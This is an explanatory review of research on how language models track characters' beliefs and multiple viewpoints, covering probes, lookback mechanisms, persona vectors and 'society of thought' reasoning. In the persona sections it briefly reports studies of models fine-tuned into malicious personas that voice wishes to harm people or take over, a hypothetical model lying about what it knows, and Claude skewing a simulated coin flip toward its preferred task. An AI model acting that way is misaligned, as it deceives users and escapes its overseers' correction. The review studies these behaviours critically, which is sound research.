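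All these edits came after the last layer, just before the network turns its activity into a prediction. They show that the prediction depends on separate beliefs about the two agents, but not that the network uses those beliefs to work out its next beliefs, as an ideal observer would.

### Counting the dimensions

The number of dimensions depends on the number of memory states in T ($|R|$) and U ($|S|$), and on the number of symbols U can send ($|X|$). The number of symbols matters because Ehrlich and colleagues divide the exchange into steps so that U has already chosen its next symbol when the observer makes a prediction. The observer therefore has to consider all $|S||X|$ combinations of U's memory state and that symbol.

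A belief about $n$ possibilities takes $n - 1$ numbers, because the last probability is whatever is left over. The joint representation covers every combination of both agents' states, so it needs

$$|S||R||X| - 1$$

dimensions. The factored representation needs $|R| - 1$ for T and $|S||X| - 1$ for U, which gives

$$|R| + |S||X| - 2.$$

If both agents have three memory states and U can send two symbols, the joint representation needs 3 × 3 × 2 − 1 = 17 dimensions and the factored one needs 3 + 3 × 2 − 2 = 7. In the experiment described above, where U had only two memory states, the figures are 11 and 5.

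The difference grows quickly with more agents, because each new agent multiplies the number of combinations but adds only one more separate belief. Ehrlich and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of the game of telephone, in which each agent's output goes to the next agent in a ring. Each agent has three memory states and three symbols, and so nine combinations:

| Agents | Joint dimensions ($9^N - 1$) | Factored dimensions ($8N$) |
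|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 16 |
| 3 | 728 | 24 |
| 4 | 6,560 | 32 |
| 5 | 59,048 | 40 |

With three or more agents, the trained networks used almost exactly as many dimensions as the factored beliefs required, again counting those that account for 95% of the variation. The joint beliefs would have required 19 dimensions for three agents and 124 for five, or 2.5 to 11 times as many as the networks used. This gap is smaller than the one in the table because the joint beliefs vary mostly along a few directions.

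If each of these agents takes eight dimensions, a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, as in the open model Qwen3.5-9B, would have room for about 500 of them. Representing Galen would take far more dimensions, and a language model also has to represent grammar and everything else in the text. But the number of viewpoints alone doesn't make tracking them infeasible, as long as the network can treat them separately.

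### Where the separation breaks down

The proof requires the observer to see everything that passes between the agents. Ehrlich and colleagues tested what happens when the observer sees only one side, a form of coarse-graining (discarding detail in the data). As when overhearing one end of a phone call, any guess about what the unheard person said depends on a guess about what the speaker is thinking, so the observer's beliefs about the two become linked.

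Researchers built a pair of agents for which representing the ideal beliefs took 8 dimensions with both sides visible and about 22 with either side hidden. The trained networks showed the same pattern less clearly, using 16 dimensions on average when they saw both sides and 28 or 27, depending on the side, when they saw only one. The network with less information used more dimensions in all ten comparisons, but the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only the dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variation.

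This limit matters for language models because ordinary writing leaves a lot out. A novel may skip a conversation that changes a character's mind, leaving the reader to infer what was said and how each character took it. The clean separation in the main experiment may therefore be unusual in real text.

The interventions also failed for some agents. In pairs that included a process called the simple nonunifilar source, edits closed 69% to 90% of the gap in three cases. In the fourth, the score was −41%, meaning the edit moved the output further from the target. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why.

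### Almost anything can count as two agents

Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of output can be written as two agents in feedback. The proof splits the probability of each new pair of symbols into two steps:

$$P(x_t, y_t \mid \text{past}) = P(y_t \mid \text{past}) \; P(x_t \mid y_t, \text{past}).$$

One agent supplies the first factor and the other the second, and each can remember as much of the past as it needs. The odd and even words of a cookbook would count as two agents by this definition, though nobody wrote the book that way. Finding such a decomposition in data, or in a network, is therefore no evidence that real agents produced it. The dimension formulas help identify decompositions that save space, but these needn't correspond to anyone's viewpoint.

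The agents in these experiments are agents only in the sense that a vending machine is one, in that they have a memory state, take inputs and produce outputs. The "beliefs" are the observer's beliefs about an agent's memory, and the memory states don't represent anything in the agent's world. If one of those states did stand for "the chocolate is in the cupboard", tracking it would amount to tracking what the agent believed, but none of the experiments included such a case. The networks also only had to predict agents they had trained on, so the results don't show whether they could predict an unfamiliar one.

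### From invented data to ordinary text

All the networks so far were small and trained on artificial symbols. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote normal-looking documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a network with 110 million parameters on the documents and looked for its beliefs about which direction was active.

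The probe's best $R^2$ was 0.49. It picked the right direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognising the current direction in the wording, and only a little from having learned how the direction moves. The result is much weaker than those on artificial symbols, although there was only one hidden variable to track.

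In large language models, the evidence so far concerns one process at a time. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for belief-like patterns on web text and found five candidates that passed a prediction test. He calls this preliminary because nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary writing. Balcells and colleagues got clearer results by prompting six open models with long sequences generated by hidden Markov models. The models' activity contained the correct belief states, but each prompt used a single process, and they left processes with several parts to future work.

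## Measurements inside large language models

Researchers can calculate what an ideal observer would believe about artificial agents, but not about people who write ordinary text. They can instead write a short story in which they know exactly what each character has seen, then look for that information inside a large language model. They can also look for character traits and for signs that a model is handling several tasks at once.

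### Reading two viewpoints from one network

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for characters' beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. After the story came a statement about the pitcher, which could be true or false from Noor's point of view and from that of an omniscient reader:

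| Story | Statement | Noor's view | Reader's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | It contains almond milk | True | True |
| Noor sees the swap | It contains oat milk | False | False |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | It contains almond milk | False | True |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | It contains oat milk | True | False |

They trained a linear probe on the output of every attention head at the final token. Probes on many heads could identify the reader's view. Probes on most heads could not identify the character's view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. Mistral has 1,024 heads, so a few probes might score well by chance, but those heads would be scattered through the network, not clustered in the middle. For some heads, a single probe could distinguish all four combinations in the table, so the same small part of the network carried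 information about both viewpoints.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the model while it answered questions about what characters believed:

| Direction of steering | True beliefs | False beliefs | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true for the reader" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
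| Towards "true for the character, false for the reader" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Before steering, the model got two thirds of the false-belief questions wrong, even though some of its attention heads encoded the character's belief. A model may therefore make little use of information that a probe can detect.

The most effective direction represents a disagreement between character and reader, so steering with it may only have made the model more likely to assume that characters are mistaken. The last column is evidence against this, since a model that always assumed a mistake would never get both versions of a story right. But the same kind of steering worked less well when the model had to infer a belief from someone's action. There, it seems mostly to have replaced one bias with another. Accuracy on false beliefs doubled from 22% to 44%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 61%, so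 the average of the two fell by four points.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take video. The videos show two agents moving between three rooms on a grid, where a closed door blocks an agent's view. Many heads from the middle layers onwards encoded the main agent's viewpoint, and Li and colleagues report that steering these heads improved the models' answers.

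The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by Bortoletto and colleagues in which changing the prompt's wording disrupted models' representations of other people's beliefs but left the omniscient view stable. Larger models and instruction-trained models represented others' beliefs better. This sensitivity to wording may be part of the reason that small changes to false-belief stories cause so many errors. It would also make it harder for a model to keep Galen's viewpoint intact through a long scene.

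Zhu and colleagues treat the omniscient view as the model's own belief, but their evidence doesn't establish that it is. To continue a fairy tale, for example, a network must track what the narrator states as fact, but it doesn't have to believe any of it.

### How a model finds what Bob believes

Probes can locate information in a model without showing how the model arrived at it. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps larger models take to work out what a character believes. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant, where Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt asks what Bob believes the bottle contains and ends with "Answer:", so the model's next word should be "beer".

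Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, does this in four overlapping stages:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the positions of the characters and objects carry tags for their order of appearance. Bob is the first character and the bottle is the first object.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the network has copied these tags to the drinks. The position of "beer" now carries the tags "first character" and "first object", along with its own tag, "first drink".
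3. By layer 34, copies of the tags for Bob and the bottle have also reached the final colon. Attention finds the drink with matching tags and brings back "first drink", which stays at the colon until about layer 52.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention finds the drink tagged "first drink" and brings back the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. They suggest that models learn this method because the story comes before the question. Storing tags beside each fact lets the network find whichever fact the question requires.

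The colon carries "first drink" for many layers before it carries "beer". To test this, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on pairs of stories and copied its internal activity at the colon from one run into the other. Suppose the first drink in the original story is beer, and the question is about Carla's cup, which holds coffee. In the second story, Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea. Copying the activity from layers after 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs. Copying it from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activity copied from those layers evidently meant "first drink", which is tea in the second story but beer in the original.

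This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the proposed mechanism predicted a specific mistake that would otherwise be hard to explain. The copied activity also came from the model's processing of real text, so it was less likely than a large steering change to put the network into an unnatural state.

Another lookback handles which characters can see each other. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the correct answer to what Bob believes the cup contains changes from "unknown" to "coffee". In layers 10 to 23, the network forms a tag for the sentence that says Bob can observe Carla. In layers 24 to 31, the question's tokens use a copy of this tag to find that sentence and retrieve information that makes the network treat Carla's action as known to Bob. This information is probably Carla's own tag, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to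 confirm that.

These stories are simpler than the usual false-belief tasks. No object is moved or mislabelled, so Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no belief about it. The prompt also states that characters believe only what they have done or seen. However, Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, the set of stories that Zhu and colleagues used, which includes false beliefs. They also studied Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, but analysed only stories for which the models answered correctly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model got only 31% of the questions right when the story said who could see whom, so smaller models may lack part of the mechanism.

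In these stories, Llama appears to keep one record of events, tagged by who did what, rather than a separate picture of the world for each character, and to compute Bob's beliefs when a question requires them. This is an efficient way to represent several viewpoints, because a new character adds a few tags instead of another copy of the story. The method resembles the short program that tracks nested beliefs by recording who was in the room. Both find the facts available to a character but not what that character would infer from them.

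### Directions for character traits

Researchers have also found internal representations of how characters behave. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2025) on persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, "evil" or a tendency to make things up. The vector is the difference between the network's average activity when its replies show the trait and when they don't:

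$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}.$$

Adding this vector to the network's activity makes the Assistant show the trait. Prompts that call for the trait and further training on examples of it also shift the activity along this direction. Chen and colleagues broke persona vectors down into more specific features. For example, the "evil" vector contains features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which are also active on ordinary text about those things.

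Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' activations, the Assistant Axis, that indicates how much the current character resembles the usual Assistant. The Assistant is at one end, close to helpful human professionals. Steering a model toward the other end makes it respond as if it were not an AI assistant. Emotional conversations can also move a model that way, and its behaviour then becomes less like the Assistant's. Post-training didn't create the axis, because it also exists in base models, where it seems to represent human characters similar to those professionals.

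A trait is much less than a way of thinking, so steering a model to be learned, confident and old-fashioned might produce a convincing imitation of Galen's manner without any of his medicine. A persona vector adds the same numbers whatever the patient's complaint, but under the rule of cure by opposites, one patient may need heat and the next cold. The vector therefore can't contain the rule, though it could still switch on a rule that the rest of the network carries out, much as Minsky's K-lines were supposed to switch on a set of agents.

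Prakash and colleagues' copying method could test for the rule itself. Researchers could give a model playing Galen the case of the fish packer, who needs a hot, dry remedy for phlegm, and the case of a baker who stands by an oven all summer and needs a cold, moist remedy for yellow bile. If the model works out the humour before choosing the remedy, copying the activity that represents the humour from the baker's case into the fish packer's should make the model prescribe something cold for the fish packer. The researchers would also need to check that the copied activity represented the humour and not just the oven. The experiments on traits and tags don't test a chain of reasoning like this.

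### One character among many

The persona selection model explains these findings by proposing that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them. It predicts that training on a reply makes the Assistant more like whoever would have given that reply. In the simplest version, this works like Bayes' rule. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $c$ a possible character, then

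$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c).$$

Suppose a network initially assigns a 2% probability to the Assistant being malicious. Suppose also that malicious programmers put a security hole in half of their programs, while honest ones do so by accident in 1% of theirs. After one insecure program, the probability of malice rises to about 50%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both kinds of programmer would be equally likely to write it, and the probability would stay at 2%.

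Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without being asked, and the models then began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Other researchers found that this didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. Marks and colleagues doubt that all post-training works by changing which persona a model simulates, citing small models that seem to have learned entirely new skills when trained on chess puzzles.

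In one experiment, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. The model extended a viewpoint beyond what its new training covered, since bird names have nothing to do with the number of states. But it may have recalled the number from old books, so the result doesn't show that it could reason as someone from that period would.

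Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although this training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. The model could therefore act out a very simple trait after learning only a description of it. Learning that Galen cured by opposites might not be enough for the model to act on that idea, because it would also have to work out which things are opposites.

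Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version, which suggests that most features keep their meaning. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that training had made broadly malicious, and found a feature that strongly controlled this behaviour. The same feature is active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be biased towards features left over from pre-training, because researchers may find them easier to interpret than new ones.

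Some behaviour doesn't fit any plausible character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No", then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the network trying to portray a knowledgeable Assistant and doing it badly, as a novelist who knows little physics might write an unconvincing physicist. That is plausible for arithmetic slips. But if every strange result counts as a bad portrayal, no result could count against the theory. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted which characters a network will portray badly.

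Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, and several of their examples come from the internals of Claude models, which outsiders generally can't examine. Much of the other evidence comes from different research groups and includes studies of open models. However, Marks and colleagues chose these studies to illustrate a theory they already found useful, so the studies test it less strongly than new predictions would.

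### Whether anything lies behind the character

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the network might have goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, it is more like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep a user engaged, even if none of the characters has that aim.

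They illustrate the last possibility with two imaginary characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might play Alice and have her lie, or it might switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. Asking about something else from 2024 in the same conversation could show which character the model is playing, because Bob wouldn't know about that either. Similarly, a model playing Galen could portray him as hiding what the model knows about germs or as not knowing it.

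The most interesting evidence comes from text that the model writes as the user rather than as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the Assistant's next task. Heads meant solving a probability problem about dice, a task Claude likes, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

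The Assistant cannot influence a coin flip, yet its preferences had affected the model's account of the result. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired those preferences; on the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything else the network writes. On either view, post-training made it harder for the model to keep viewpoints separate, at least in this test. Such mixing might also help explain why characters in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' story experiments so often did what the model would have done without a persona.

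On the other hand, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. It continued the text as a base model would and showed no goals of its own, though a model that had such goals might be expected to show them when it isn't playing the Assistant.

### Several tasks in one pass

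Noor's story requires a model to track two viewpoints, but each answer follows a single set of instructions. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, tested whether a model can follow several sets at once. They filled a prompt with solved addition problems whose answers were written in digits or in English, French or Spanish words. The four kinds were equally common and randomly ordered. The prompt ended with an unsolved problem, "91 + 83 →".

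In one such test, Llama-3 70B gave a probability of 52% to one form of the correct answer and between 11% and 22% to each of the other three, for a total of 98%. Xiong and colleagues describe the output roughly as a weighted average over tasks:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

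A model can have this ability without training on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a small transformer to copy one character from a string of eight. All the examples in a training prompt used the same position, such as the second character or the sixth. When a new prompt contained equal numbers of examples for those two positions, the model gave each answer a probability of about half.

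They also looked at task vectors in the pretrained model Llama-3 8B. These are patterns of activity that represent the task a prompt calls for. A prompt that mixed examples of two tasks produced a vector roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks. When they put the average of two task vectors into the model, it gave probability to both tasks' answers, but it also gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with a mixed prompt, so averaging only partly explains how the model handles mixed prompts.

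The mixture usually doesn't last beyond the first token. Once the model starts an answer in French, it continues in French, which Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse". The same thing happens in twenty questions, where each answer a chatbot gives rules out some of the objects it could still name. Collapse is a problem for anyone who wants several answers from a single run, but readers would want this consistency from a character.

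Task superposition is thus good evidence that one forward pass can prepare answers to several simple tasks, but not that a model can reason from several viewpoints at once. The tasks are also alternatives, and the model divides its probability among them because the prompt doesn't specify which one to do. In a scene with Galen and a bacteriologist, both men are definitely present, and the model has to keep track of both while only one speaks. Zhu and colleagues' probes are closer to this situation because they detected the character's view and the reader's view in the network at the same time. But those views differed only about a simple fact, not in their rules of inference.

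### Concepts ready to be put into words

A model that simulates two physicians together may also need to keep both their ideas available for reasoning. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic, and only a small part becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts adjusting one's posture, which is automatic, with planning where to go shopping, which is deliberate. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have developed something that works similarly.

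The Jacobian lens is a method for finding concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize". It measures how internal activity affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). This gives it an advantage over an ordinary probe. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes the resulting set of representations as lying in a band of intermediate layers.

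The human workspace is usually thought to hold very little at a time. If a model's workspace were equally small, the model might struggle to reason as both Galen and the bacteriologist in the same forward pass. But a count of the concepts in a workspace wouldn't show how many viewpoints the model is representing. "Phlegm" and "tuberculosis" could both be available there with nothing to indicate which physician suspects which. The network might store that elsewhere, perhaps in tags like those for Bob and Carla. It can also retrieve either man's earlier words from the text at every new token, so a small workspace might limit a model less than it limits a person who has to remember the conversation.

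## Studies of multiple viewpoints in written reasoning

Reasoning models often produce text that reads like an argument with itself. While working on a chemistry problem, the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", contradicting something it had written earlier. A reader could interpret this as one chemist criticizing another's suggestion, or as a single chemist reconsidering.

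In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that training models for correct answers leads them to write conversation-like exchanges among several viewpoints. They call this a "society of thought" and argue that these exchanges make the models more accurate. They compared the written reasoning of different models, steered one model's internal activity and trained small models.

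### Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones

Kim and colleagues had six models write out their reasoning on 8,262 problems from standard tests of logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. Two were reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B. The other four were ordinary chatbots, including DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, and Qwen-2.5-32B, which shares one with QwQ-32B.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted how often the model that wrote each text answered its own question, moved to a different idea or approach ("perspective shift"), disagreed with or corrected an earlier view ("conflict of perspectives"), and combined conflicting views ("reconciliation"). Its counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's.

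| Behaviour | R1, average per text | V3, average per text | R1's lead over V3, adjusted | QwQ's lead over Qwen, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 6.74 | 3.07 | 35 points | 46 points |
| Perspective shift | 3.47 | 1.09 | 21 points | 38 points |
| Conflict of perspectives | 3.19 | 1.50 | 1 point | 29 points |
| Reconciliation | 1.97 | 0.61 | 19 points | 34 points |

The adjusted leads are differences in the percentage of texts that show a behaviour more than once. They compare models on the same problems and adjust for text length, because longer texts have more room for every behaviour. After this adjustment, R1 did not show clearly more conflict than V3 ($p = 0.127$). This fits poorly with the theory, since disagreement is the behaviour that most suggests a second viewpoint. QwQ did show a large excess of conflict.

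Length affects these comparisons. The judge also counted how often each model gave information, opinions or suggestions, and found about 58 such statements per text for R1 and 15 for V3. R1 made about four times as many statements but showed each conversational behaviour only two to three times as often, so these behaviours were rarer per statement in R1's reasoning than in V3's. In QwQ's reasoning, every behaviour except question-and-answer was more common per statement than in Qwen's.

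Some other signs of dialogue increased far more than length did. R1's texts contained an average of 2.67 requests for information and 3.59 expressions of agreement, compared with 0.01 and 0.18 in V3's. R1's reasoning therefore reads more like a conversation, although the evidence that it contains more disagreement is weak.

Conversational behaviour was also more common on harder problems. R1 averaged about six conflicts per text on graduate-level science questions and half a conflict on simple true-or-false logic. But a model will write more and have more mistakes to correct on harder problems, whether or not it simulates different perspectives.

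Kim and colleagues estimate that social behaviours account for more than 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. The estimate comes from a statistical analysis of texts that the models had already written, so it can't establish that the behaviours caused the correct answers. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because the paper gives R1 a total advantage of 26 percentage points but the parts it lists add up to 14.

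### What the judge counts as a viewpoint

Gemini also counted the viewpoints in each text, assigned every passage to one of them, described each viewpoint's expertise and filled in a short personality questionnaire for each. It found five viewpoints in R1's chemistry reasoning, including an "Associative Expert" who recalls similar reactions and a "Critical Verifier" who looks for errors. When R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini found seven. It found one viewpoint in V3's attempt at each task.

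To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It attributed 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers, 76% when there were three and 69% when there were four. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number.

This shows that Gemini can tell different speakers apart, but not how often it finds several viewpoints in one person's writing, because every debate had at least two speakers. The rank correlation can't detect overcounting either, since a judge that always counted twice as many speakers as there were would score a perfect 1. A better check would include essays by single authors who raise objections to their own arguments.

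The judge's instructions would probably make it do badly on such essays. They list "but", "wait" and "let me check" as possible signs of a separate perspective, along with corrections, moves between subproblems and changes from calculation to verification. They also require the judge to treat each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives. If Galen took a patient's history, made a diagnosis and then reconsidered it, the judge could count three perspectives, even though he relied on the theory of the four humours throughout.

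For example, one of the small models that Kim and colleagues trained was trying to make 14 from the numbers 3, 56, 66 and 44. Gemini assigned its lines "Let's try some combinations" and "None of these combinations seem to solve the problem" to two different personas. Kim and colleagues take the model's use of "we" as a sign that the two personas recognise themselves as a group, but mathematicians working alone also write "we".

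The personality scores have a similar weakness. R1's viewpoints varied more than V3's in agreeableness and neuroticism, but the judge may have inferred these traits from the kind of reasoning in each passage. The Critical Verifier, the viewpoint that finds mistakes, got the lowest possible score for agreeableness. Another viewpoint, which struggled to picture a molecule, got the highest possible score for neuroticism. Any text that includes both checking and hesitation could get similarly varied scores.

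### Amplifying a marker of surprise

Comparing models can't separate the effects of conversation from the other effects of training, so Kim and colleagues used steering. They worked with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate R1. A sparse autoencoder had already divided the activity in one of the model's middle layers into 32,768 features. The researchers chose a feature that responds to words such as "Oh!" when they express surprise or realisation. About 66% of the texts in which the feature was active were conversations.

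The model then played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. The results on 1,024 problems were:

| Steering | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Surprise feature reduced | 23.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Surprise feature amplified | 54.8% |

Amplifying the feature also increased all four conversational behaviours, even after an adjustment for length. Stronger steering in either direction reduced accuracy.

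For comparison, Kim and colleagues amplified 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, testing each on 16 problems. The conversational features improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than the others. This difference is some evidence that conversation helps, but the surprise feature improved accuracy by almost 28 points, so most of that gain probably comes from something more specific than conversation in general.

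The two groups also differed in that only the conversational features had to be active near the beginnings of sentences. A model often decides what to try next at the start of a sentence, so a feature that acts there could affect problem-solving even if it has nothing to do with conversation.

Surprise may have raised accuracy so much simply because it stopped the model from settling for its first answer. In one problem, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote a short paragraph, used numbers it didn't have, such as 2.5, and got the answer wrong. With steering, it tried many combinations, found that $(46 + 54) + (52 - 77) = 75$, and checked the result. The steered text was many times longer. The accuracy figures above aren't adjusted for length, so they don't show how much of the gain came from a longer search.

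The feature may also trigger checking directly. Amplifying it added 5.8 explicit checks of a result per text, but only about one perspective shift and one conflict, though only the counts of shifts and conflicts are adjusted for text length. Kim and colleagues estimate that about 22% of the improvement came through checking, backtracking and two other problem-solving strategies. They call the rest a direct effect, but this only means that these four strategies don't explain it. It could come from conversation, a longer search or something else.

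They also looked for signs of more varied characters inside the network. Steering activated more of the features that another model classified as related to personality or expertise. Those classes are very broad. Nearly half of all the features count as expertise, and 13 of the 16 expertise features the paper lists concern numbers or mathematics, as one would expect from more arithmetic.

Two features appear in both the personality and expertise lists, with incompatible descriptions. Feature 26139, for example, represents phrases about "social interaction and community engagement" in one list and mathematical concepts related to integers in the other. At least one of these descriptions is probably wrong, so the lists are very weak evidence that the model simulated a wider range of people.

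### Training for accuracy and training on dialogue

In the training experiments, Kim and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train a base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to play Countdown better. Correct answers earned 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. The model also asked and answered more questions and showed more conflict, although the reward did not encourage either. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly changed.

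This is good evidence that rewarding accuracy encourages text that the judge labels conversational, at least in a game where the obvious method is trial and error. It is weaker evidence that the reward encouraged several viewpoints. In the attempt to make 14, one passage lists four sums and marks each total as wrong. Gemini counted four conflicts of perspective there, along with four questions answered, four perspective shifts and four checks. The same four failures apparently produced all of these counts, so the measures can't distinguish conversation from checking here.

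Kim and colleagues then tested whether starting with dialogue makes this training faster. A larger model wrote two sets of solutions to the same problems, all with correct answers. One set consisted of conversations among two to four characters, and the other of monologues. Copies of the small models trained on 500 examples from one set or the other before starting reinforcement learning:

| Model | Step of reinforcement learning | Accuracy after dialogue | Accuracy after monologue |
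|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

The two Qwen models eventually converged, so dialogue helped Qwen improve faster at first but gave it no lasting advantage. The paper is inconsistent about Llama. According to its main text, the monologue model levelled off at around 18%, less than half the dialogue model's score, but according to the caption to its graphs, the dialogue and monologue models eventually converged. The abstract of the version of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* listed by the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference mentions faster improvement over base models but not the comparison with monologue.

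Kim and colleagues conclude that the models trained on dialogues learned faster because of the conversational structure itself. However, the dialogues also showed errors being corrected, which the monologues often didn't. In one example, the characters need two numbers that multiply to 14 and have no common factor. One character wrongly rejects 2 and 7, another objects, and together they reach the right answer. The monologue for the same problem goes straight to the right answer. The prompt for generating the dialogues also stated that disagreements can be helpful. The models trained on dialogues may therefore have learned faster because they had seen errors and corrections, which a monologue can also contain.

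A fairer comparison would add a third set of examples in which one person makes and corrects the same mistakes at the same length. If those monologues worked as well as the dialogues, the extra characters would be unnecessary.

In a final experiment, models first trained on Countdown dialogues were faster at learning to identify false political claims. This suggests that the dialogues taught a general skill. But the comparison models had no earlier training on worked solutions, so monologues might have helped just as much.

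### Which behaviours accompany correct answers

If several viewpoints make reasoning models more accurate, one might expect the behaviours that reasoning training adds to accompany correct answers. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested a version of this on 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o read 15,282 pieces of reasoning and marked which of nine behaviours each contained. For each behaviour $b$, they calculated

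$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent}).$$

The table shows four of the behaviours. The frequencies are ranges across six tests, some of which included images, and the lift is for text-only tests.

| Behaviour | Frequency in reasoning models | Frequency in other models | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting itself | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 points |
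| Considering alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 point |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 points |
| Showing confidence that fits the reasoning | Similar | Similar | +80 points |

Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that reasoning training mostly adds behaviours other than those most closely associated with correct answers. They describe lift only as an association, and part of the pattern may come from the difficulty of the questions, because a hard question makes a model express more doubt and also makes it more likely to fail.

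Researchers had one small model answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared its answers to each problem with one another. The reasoning version was 27 percentage points more accurate when it corrected itself than when it didn't. The difference was 5 points for considering alternatives and less than 1 point for expressing uncertainty. Self-correction therefore looks much more useful than its overall lift suggests.

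The very large accuracy gain associated with well-judged confidence is somewhat suspect, because GPT-4o could see the correct answer while judging. Text-only answers were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o marked their confidence as appropriate and 20% of the time when it didn't, so it may have based this label partly on whether the answer was right.

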